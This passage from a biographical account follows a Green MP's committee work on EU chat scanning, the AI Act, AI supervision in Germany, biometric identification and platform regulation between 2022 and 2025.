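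Elina Eickstädt of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, rejected the regulation entirely. She calculated that a filter that made mistakes in 1 per cent of cases would produce ten million false reports a day if it scanned a billion messages. The 1 per cent was an assumption, and programs that compare files with known images make far fewer mistakes. Her objection is strongest for new images and grooming, where a program has to interpret what it finds.

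Markus Hartmann, the head of North Rhine-Westphalia's cybercrime prosecutors, took a similar position. He welcomed the attempt to improve investigations, the duty to report and the planned EU centre. Most of the offences he dealt with took place on ordinary messengers, chat platforms and file hosts rather than the dark web. His office had worked with AI since 2017 and had found it good at testing an existing suspicion but unsuitable for creating one. He warned that even a single-digit error rate would bring too many innocent people to the authorities' attention. He wanted providers to look only for known material, on their own servers, and to leave encrypted messages alone. He said that "compromised encryption" amounts to no encryption. His opposition to scanning devices carries particular weight because he had the most to gain from additional evidence.

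Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, an association of civil-liberties groups, objected that people's messages would be searched because of the service they used, without any reasonable suspicion against them. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 30. Sitzung* (2023) records all three statements.

The fullest case for the proposal came from outside the hearing, in ECPAT's *Statement on the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2023), which answers the committee's written questions from the point of view of a children's rights organisation. Companies had reported 85 million abuse images and videos worldwide in 2021, and cases in the German police statistics had more than doubled to over 39,000. ECPAT argued that detection orders were a last resort, which an authority could issue only if the need to protect children outweighed the harm to users' rights. Staff at the EU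 centre would check reports before any police force received them. ECPAT also argued that there would be no hidden surveillance, because providers had to tell users about an order.

Human checks would be an important safeguard against wrongful investigations, but they would not protect people's privacy, because staff would have to look at the private pictures that a program had wrongly reported. ECPAT also corrected the committee's description of the orders, pointing out that they did not require a suspicion that abuse material was circulating on the service. The correction is accurate, but it also supports Jakubowska's argument.

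ECPAT also accused the parliamentary groups of bias in choosing the witnesses, the hearing's name and the questions. The former Pirate MEP Patrick Breyer, a leading opponent of the plan, reported criticism from every side in his *Chat control/Child Sexual Abuse Regulation expert hearing*, so the two camps agree that the proposal had no real defender at the hearing. The groups had not ignored child protection, though. According to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023), the SPD proposed Joachim Türk of the Kinderschutzbund, Germany's child protection association. Türk also opposed searching private messages and, in Breyer's account, found that the regulation "goes too far in key points".

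Rößner chaired this hearing and took the role's neutrality seriously enough to ask whether anyone had visible stickers on their laptops. She introduced the proposal, reported that many experts doubted its effectiveness and proportionality, and asked the witnesses what they would change. She came close to a verdict in her introduction when she said that blanket surveillance of private communication would be hard to reconcile with fundamental rights. But this sentence directly follows her summary of the critics and reads as part of it, so it is weak evidence of her own position. Her party, the Greens, had rejected measures to scan private communication in its coalition agreement with the SPD and FDP.

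The EU governments did not agree on a common position until November 2025, when they dropped compulsory scanning.

### Generative AI, May 2023

The Commission had written its AI proposal for systems with a particular purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon using one program to write letters, computer code and school essays. Such programs run on foundation models, which a company trains on huge amounts of data and others can adapt to many uses. "General-purpose AI" is the broader term for AI without a single intended use. It is unclear how a law that sorts AI by its use should classify a model with so many possible uses.

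When the committee held its hearing on 24 May 2023, the EU institutions differed on how to regulate foundation models. The Commission's draft had no special rules for them. The Council wanted the Commission to work out the details after the law was passed. Two committees of the European Parliament had voted on 11 May for duties that would apply directly to foundation models, including transparency about AI-generated content. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) shows that the witnesses were divided over whether responsibility should fall on the company that trains a model or the one that puts it to a particular use.

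Andrulis, whose company trained such models, argued that responsibility should lie with the user. He said that a computer maker does not have to answer for the nasty letters people write on its machines, and that Aleph Alpha could neither foresee nor control what its customers did. Rasmus Rothe, chair of the German AI association, added that the three drafts showed how quickly any text would become outdated. He preferred private certification and expert panels that could adapt faster than a legislature.

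Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed with the comparison. She said that bias, privacy problems and the lack of explanations arise when a company trains a model, and that every product built on the model inherits them. She compared the model to clay and the product to a vase. The supplier has to make sure that the clay is not poisonous, the potter is responsible for the design, and the buyer should not throw the vase at anyone. Catelijne Muller, again a witness, responded to the complaint that some requirements were technically impossible. She said that if nobody could build a car with brakes, society would give up cars rather than stop requiring brakes.

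The case for giving both companies duties is stronger under Wachter's model than under Andrulis's. A business that rents access to an AI model cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot correct faults it doesn't know about. Andrulis was right that the developer cannot foresee every use, but that is a reason to limit its duties to what it controls.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), proposed roughly this division. All models would meet a few minimum standards, for instance on training data and illegal content. The more expensive risk management would apply only to high-risk uses, and companies along the chain would have to give each other the necessary information. He feared that heavier duties on every model would leave the market to Google and Microsoft. Hacker disclosed that he had advised the European Parliament and that its draft contained some of his ideas.

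This hearing is the best record of Rößner's part in the AI debate in these years, because she both chaired it and asked the Greens' questions. In her introduction she said that lawmakers had to promote innovation and new business models while controlling the risks to fundamental rights, consumers, data protection and security. She called for clear rules that would give companies legal certainty and protect the people affected, and suggested "Made in Europe" as a trademark for trustworthy generative AI. Most of the witnesses could have agreed with all of this, and she did not say which of the three drafts she preferred.

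Rößner first asked Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, whether the AI Act could borrow from the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. This might have addressed the small firms' complaints without exempting the largest providers. Helberger supported different duties for large and small providers, but did not want to free small ones from all responsibility. User numbers are an awkward measure for a model that reaches people through other companies' products, and the final AI Act relied mainly on computing power instead.

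Microsoft had built ChatGPT's technology into its search engine Bing, whose risks it already had to analyse under the Digital Services Act. Rößner asked whether these analyses would reveal how such models affected society. Helberger hoped so, but warned against leaving Microsoft and Google to assess these effects.

Rößner then turned to influence over public opinion, the subject she had worked on longest. She asked whether foundation models could gain such influence and whether media law needed to respond. Helberger answered that the models had no such power but that their providers might, especially if they partnered with search engines or social networks. Helberger favoured monitoring this through the rules on media concentration and was very wary of regulating AI through the European Media Freedom Act, which the EU was then negotiating.

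In the second round each group had only three minutes for questions and answers together. Rößner put three questions to Hacker at once:

- She asked what German lawmakers could do about AI-generated disinformation before the AI Act applied. The Digital Services Act covered a false text once somebody had posted it, but not the program that had produced it. Hacker suggested that registered organisations could test models and report dangerous answers, which the developers would then have to prevent quickly.
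- She wanted to know whether copyright holders could in practice forbid the use of their works for training, as EU law allowed. Hacker said there was no standard way to declare such a veto. Authors often did not know about it, and developers could not search 20 million items by hand for a notice.
- She asked whether the European Parliament's plans on the carbon footprint of AI went far enough. Hacker thought they went in the right direction but wanted more transparency and compulsory assessments.

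Questions like these reflect Rößner's earlier work as media and consumer spokesperson and show what she considered important, but not which answers she favoured. She had already taken a position on the environment, however. In *Digitalisierung zum Treiber des Klimaschutzes machen!*, Rößner, Außendorf and colleagues (2022) attributed 2 to 4 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions to digital technology and called for a digital sustainability law. They thought digitalisation would help the climate only if politicians actively shaped it, and would otherwise harm it. The paper covered digital technology in general, so it is evidence of her interest in AI's energy use, but not of what she wanted the AI Act to say about it.

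Rößner closed the hearing by saying that many questions remained open. The committee planned to question the government about the negotiations again two sittings later and to invite someone from the Commission.

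## From the AI Act agreement to her departure, late 2023 to 2026

By autumn 2023 the AI Act had reached the trilogue, the closed talks where the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording of an EU law. The Digital Affairs Committee questioned the government about these talks, then turned to what Germany itself would have to do. Rößner chaired the main sittings, on 15 November and 13 December 2023, 15 May 2024 and 29 January 2025. She also asked questions for the Greens in each of them, so her views are easier to find than in September 2022, when her deputy was in the chair.

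### The London summit and the CDU/CSU motion

On 15 November 2023 the committee discussed the AI Safety Summit, which the British government had held two weeks earlier, together with a CDU/CSU motion on what Germany should demand in the trilogue.

Digital ministers from 28 countries had met companies, researchers and civil-society groups at the summit. The governments agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most capable AI systems, and Britain announced an expert panel under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), Parsa Marvi of the SPD raised the complaint that the summit had concentrated on distant dangers and neglected present ones. Anna Christmann, the first signatory of the Greens' 2018 paper on AI and now speaking for the economics ministry, partly agreed and said such talks also had to cover the effects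 of existing models. The FDP's Maximilian Mordhorst worried instead that nobody had talked about the benefits. Officials replied that Germany had pushed for a session on the benefits, but that risks had dominated. The government had no plans for a safety institute like the ones announced in Britain and the United States.

Reinhard Brandl presented the CDU/CSU motion. He said that 73 per cent of large AI models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China, so Germany should think less about regulating the few European models and more about how to get others built.

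Rößner rejected the motion for two main reasons. The CDU/CSU wanted uniform enforcement but no EU authority to ensure it, which she called inconsistent. The motion also left out biometric mass surveillance and sustainability. Her first objection is reasonable but not conclusive, because national authorities can also coordinate through a joint board. The second is stronger, since biometric identification was one of the main disputes in Brussels at the time. She also rejected the charge that the government was neglecting AI. She said so many international bodies were working on AI that the difficulty was tying their work together.

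The other groups had different objections. Armand Zorn said the motion did not go far enough for the SPD, which preferred to influence the talks through the government. Mordhorst agreed with much of it but thought it neglected civil rights, for instance by calling for AI to use more personal data without setting limits. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left complained that it would take systems for job advertisements off the high-risk list, although some had already been found to carry a risk of discrimination. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD liked the call for less bureaucracy but found many of the demands too abstract. The SPD, Greens, FDP and Left voted against the motion, only the CDU/CSU voted for it, and the AfD abstained.

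### The December agreement

Negotiators in Brussels reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Five days later, two ministries reported to the committee, although neither had the full text.

The deal divided foundation models into two tiers. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation, would count as posing a systemic risk and face heavier duties. Franziska Brantner, a Green junior minister in the economics ministry, had heard that this covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Other models would mainly have to meet transparency rules, and codes of practice would fill in the details. Brantner added that a model's number of users might also help determine whether it belonged in the upper tier. Rößner had raised a similar idea in May 2023, when she asked about borrowing from the Digital Services Act.

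Before the final talks, Germany, France and Italy had called in a joint paper for lighter rules on foundation models. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023) shows that members disagreed about whether the paper had worked. Brandl thought the negotiators had largely ignored it, while Brantner said it had made a very noticeable difference. Brandl's CDU colleague Thomas Jarzombek called the outcome the "worst of both worlds", because it allowed biometric recognition and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. Mordhorst welcomed Jarzombek's criticism as the first clear statement against biometric surveillance he had heard from the CDU/CSU. Mordhorst and Marvi asked mostly about the details, while Benkstein asked whether the government now thought the law had been done properly.

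Rößner disagreed with Jarzombek and thought it was right to conclude the talks, because companies and citizens needed legal certainty. She was endorsing the existence of a deal more than its contents, which nobody in the room could yet fully judge. Most of her questions were practical. She asked how Germany would enforce the law with about 200 product-safety authorities, and who would write the technical standards, and by when. Brantner said that standards bodies would write them by consensus, which was "not entirely trivial", but gave no date. Rößner closed by saying that the real work was only now beginning.

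### Who supervises AI in Germany

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in Germany without being rewritten as national law, but Germany had to choose the authorities that would enforce it. One kind of authority approves the organisations that test high-risk systems. The other, a market surveillance authority, checks products on sale and can act against those that break the rules. The Commission supervises the large general-purpose models.

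The committee heard experts on these choices on 15 May 2024, before the government had introduced a bill. The leading candidate was the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks and had just become Germany's coordinator for the Digital Services Act. The data protection authorities had also volunteered for the role.

Robert Kilian of the German AI association, who also ran a company that tests AI systems, favoured a federal authority such as the Network Agency. He argued mainly from Germany's experience with data protection, which federal authorities and those of the sixteen states supervise separately. Founders had told him that the authorities were much stricter in Berlin and Hamburg than in Munich. Lina Ehrig of the consumer organisation vzbv also leaned towards the Network Agency, because it already coordinated federal and state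 bodies, but she said the data protection authorities would be involved in most cases anyway, since AI systems so often process personal data.

Patrick Glauner, the AI professor who had testified in 2022, did not believe a single authority could supervise everything from farming to mechanical engineering. He wanted the existing specialist authorities to learn about AI, and he opposed giving the job to data protection or consumer advocates because he feared this would harm competitiveness. The governance expert Lajla Fetic declined to recommend one option. She said the Network Agency knew about products but would need staff who understood fundamental rights, while the data protection authorities understood those rights but would need product expertise. She thought a new authority would take too long to build.

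Despite their differences, nearly everyone wanted one point of contact, and nearly everyone wanted BaFin, the financial regulator, to keep supervising banks. The constitutional problem was harder. David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor in Speyer, warned that Germany could give the task to the federation or to the states, but could not have a central federal AI office work jointly with state authorities, because the Basic Law does not permit that kind of mixed administration. If he was right, Kilian's plan for a federal task force to guide the state authorities would have been hard to carry out.

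Rößner asked Roth-Isigkeit whether a federal solution would require a constitutional amendment, a treaty with the states or a law that needed their consent. He thought the federation could act under its existing power over economic law. He added that a colleague preferred a treaty in case the federal supervisor also had to oversee state authorities' own use of AI.

According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), Rößner called in her introduction for legal certainty, little bureaucracy and a powerful supervisor. When she asked Ehrig to choose between the Network Agency and the data protection authorities, she gave a point in favour of each: the agency already managed the forum of German market surveillance authorities, while the AI Act already gave the data protection authorities special tasks. The transcript does not show which she preferred.

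She was more sceptical about the advisory board that Ehrig and AlgorithmWatch wanted, with members from civil society, research and business. Ehrig's model was the board for the Digital Services Act. Rößner objected that checking products is different from regulating content, and asked Kilian Groß of the European Commission whether such a board would add anything. He replied that the EU already had similar bodies and that Germany could decide for itself.

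Her last question was how regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, could help start-ups and still protect fundamental rights. Roth-Isigkeit suggested that the states could run advice centres and that the government should resume work on a general law for such experiments. Glauner warned against expecting too much, because companies in a sandbox still have to meet all the requirements of the AI Act, although the authority may refrain from fining them. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the start-up association was more hopeful, provided that a young company could enter as a whole, without needing separate approval each time it changed its product.

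Oliver Suchy of the DGB wanted Germany to use another freedom the AI Act gives member states, to protect employees more strictly. He called for compulsory assessments of how AI would affect a workplace, and for works councils to have a say before an employer introduced it. He said management had usually already decided by the time it consulted them.

The coalition broke up in November 2024 without passing an implementing law, and Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities. In September 2025 the digital ministry of the new CDU/CSU-SPD government published a draft that gave the Network Agency the central role and left financial services to BaFin. The cabinet approved a bill along these lines in February 2026, close to what Kilian and Ehrig had recommended.

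Rößner had good reason to ask about standards. Kilian had told the hearing that companies needed them by autumn 2025 at the latest to be ready for the high-risk rules in August 2026. The standards were late, and the Commission proposed delaying the rules. The EU's amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The law postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

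### Biometric identification

The coalition had promised in 2021 to ban biometric recognition in public places entirely. In the trilogue, however, the government wanted to ban only live remote biometric identification and let the police search recordings afterwards.

In November 2023 Domscheit-Berg asked the justice ministry where live identification ended and retrospective identification began. Malte Büttner, the official responsible, said that identification was no longer live once a recording was complete. He considered it more important that live systems identify everyone who passes, whereas investigators search a recording for a particular person in a particular case. Domscheit-Berg replied that the police could film every demonstration, keep the recordings and run their database of suspects over them the next day. Each search would have a specific reason, but everybody present would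 still have been checked. Büttner admitted that the AI Act could not entirely prevent this. He relied on the courts and on German law, which would require a judge's approval for serious intrusions.

Domscheit-Berg had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Büttner's distinction limits why the police may search but not how many people's faces they compare.

Germany did not get its full ban on live identification either. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry told the committee in December that most governments had wanted exceptions, including France, which was preparing for the Olympic Games. The final law kept a few exceptions for the police, with strict safeguards. A member state has to pass its own law before its police may use these exceptions, and it may restrict retrospective searches more tightly than the EU does. Asked whether Germany would do so, the government said it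 was too early to tell.

At the May 2024 hearing, Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch called for a complete ban. He saw no sensible distinction between live and retrospective identification, since both could deter people from attending demonstrations. He thought retrospective searches might even be worse, because they allow the police to build profiles of people's behaviour and give them a reason to store recordings for longer. He argued that German law provided no basis for either method and that the implementing law should make this clear.

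Ehrig was concerned about private companies, which the ban does not cover. People who object to a shop's cameras must rely on data protection law, which she said they could hardly enforce in practice. She also wanted an explicit ban for private users.

Roth-Isigkeit agreed with Vieth-Ditlmann that existing police powers were no longer a sufficient legal basis. He thought the Bundestag could ban private use at any time through the Federal Data Protection Act, but that a ban for the police would be harder because the states are responsible for preventing danger and could pass their own laws within the limits of the AI Act and the constitution. This meant that the Bundestag alone could not keep the coalition's 2021 promise.

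Tobias Bacherle, not Rößner, had asked him about this for the Greens. Bacherle wanted to know how Germany could use its freedom as fully as possible, so the group evidently favoured stricter rules than the EU minimum. Rößner's criticism of the CDU/CSU motion suggests that she did too. But she did not say in these sittings whether she would have banned retrospective searches, the point on which the Greens and their own government were most likely to disagree.

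Policy then moved toward allowing more facial recognition. After a knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the coalition drew up a security package that included a power for federal investigators to compare suspects' faces with pictures on the internet. The Bundestag passed the package in October, but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, blocked that part. The CDU/CSU and SPD revived the idea in their 2025 coalition agreement. In July 2025, police in Hesse began live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station under a state law, using the power Roth-Isigkeit had described.

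### The platforms stay away

On 29 January 2025, less than four weeks before a federal election, the committee discussed disinformation and the Digital Services Act. Rößner had invited X, TikTok and Meta, but all three declined two days beforehand, saying they were busy and the invitation had come at too short notice. She wrote to them again, and only X replied, declining again. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) records her telling the committee that this was, "to put it mildly", not acceptable. The SPD and CDU/CSU agreed with her.

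Bundestag committees cannot normally force private companies to appear. But Renate Nikolay of the European Commission said that all the platforms, including X, had come the week before to a round table on the election with regulators, who can open proceedings against them. Mordhorst suspected that the new American government was another reason for the companies' absence from the committee, since Vice President JD Vance had threatened tariffs over European rules for platforms.

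Nikolay said that the Digital Services Act does not decide which opinions are allowed, and that it requires very large platforms to reduce risks, including risks to elections. The Commission had opened ten formal proceedings. It had also ordered TikTok to preserve data about its recommendation system after the annulled presidential election in Romania, and had given X a similar order. Klaus Müller, the president of the Network Agency, described a stress test planned for that week. Officials, platforms and others would practise what to do if, for example, someone posted an illegal slander about a leading candidate the day before the vote.

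Rößner asked how Meta's and Google's cuts to their voluntary commitments affected these risks. Nikolay said Meta had changed nothing in Europe so far, despite an announcement by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Google had withdrawn from its specific commitments on fact-checking but kept many others. Rößner also asked whether the law helped to protect minors on platforms based abroad, and whether researchers were getting the data it entitled them to. Nikolay admitted that access to public data was still "a bit bumpy", and said the Commission was preparing rules for more detailed access.

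That afternoon the Bundestag had passed a CDU/CSU motion on migration with votes from the AfD, and the sitting ended early because the SPD and Greens called emergency meetings of their parliamentary groups. Rößner broke off the discussion and let the remaining members submit their questions in writing. Domscheit-Berg, who had not yet spoken, protested that she was the one who had asked for the subject.

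### Leaving the Bundestag

Rößner announced in July 2024 that she would not stand again. The next election was due in September 2025, but the coalition's collapse brought it forward to 23 February. She had decided before the collapse, so neither that nor the election result can explain her decision.

The Greens fell from 14.7 to 11.6 per cent of the vote, according to BRF, and returned to opposition. The FDP lost all its seats. Das Parlament reported that the new Bundestag had to hold its first meeting by 25 March 2025. Rößner's membership ended with that meeting, after more than fifteen years.

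Hansjörg Durz of the CSU, who had sat on Rößner's committee, became chair of its successor, which also deals with modernising the state. Rebecca Lenhard, a new member from Nuremberg, took over digital policy for the Greens.
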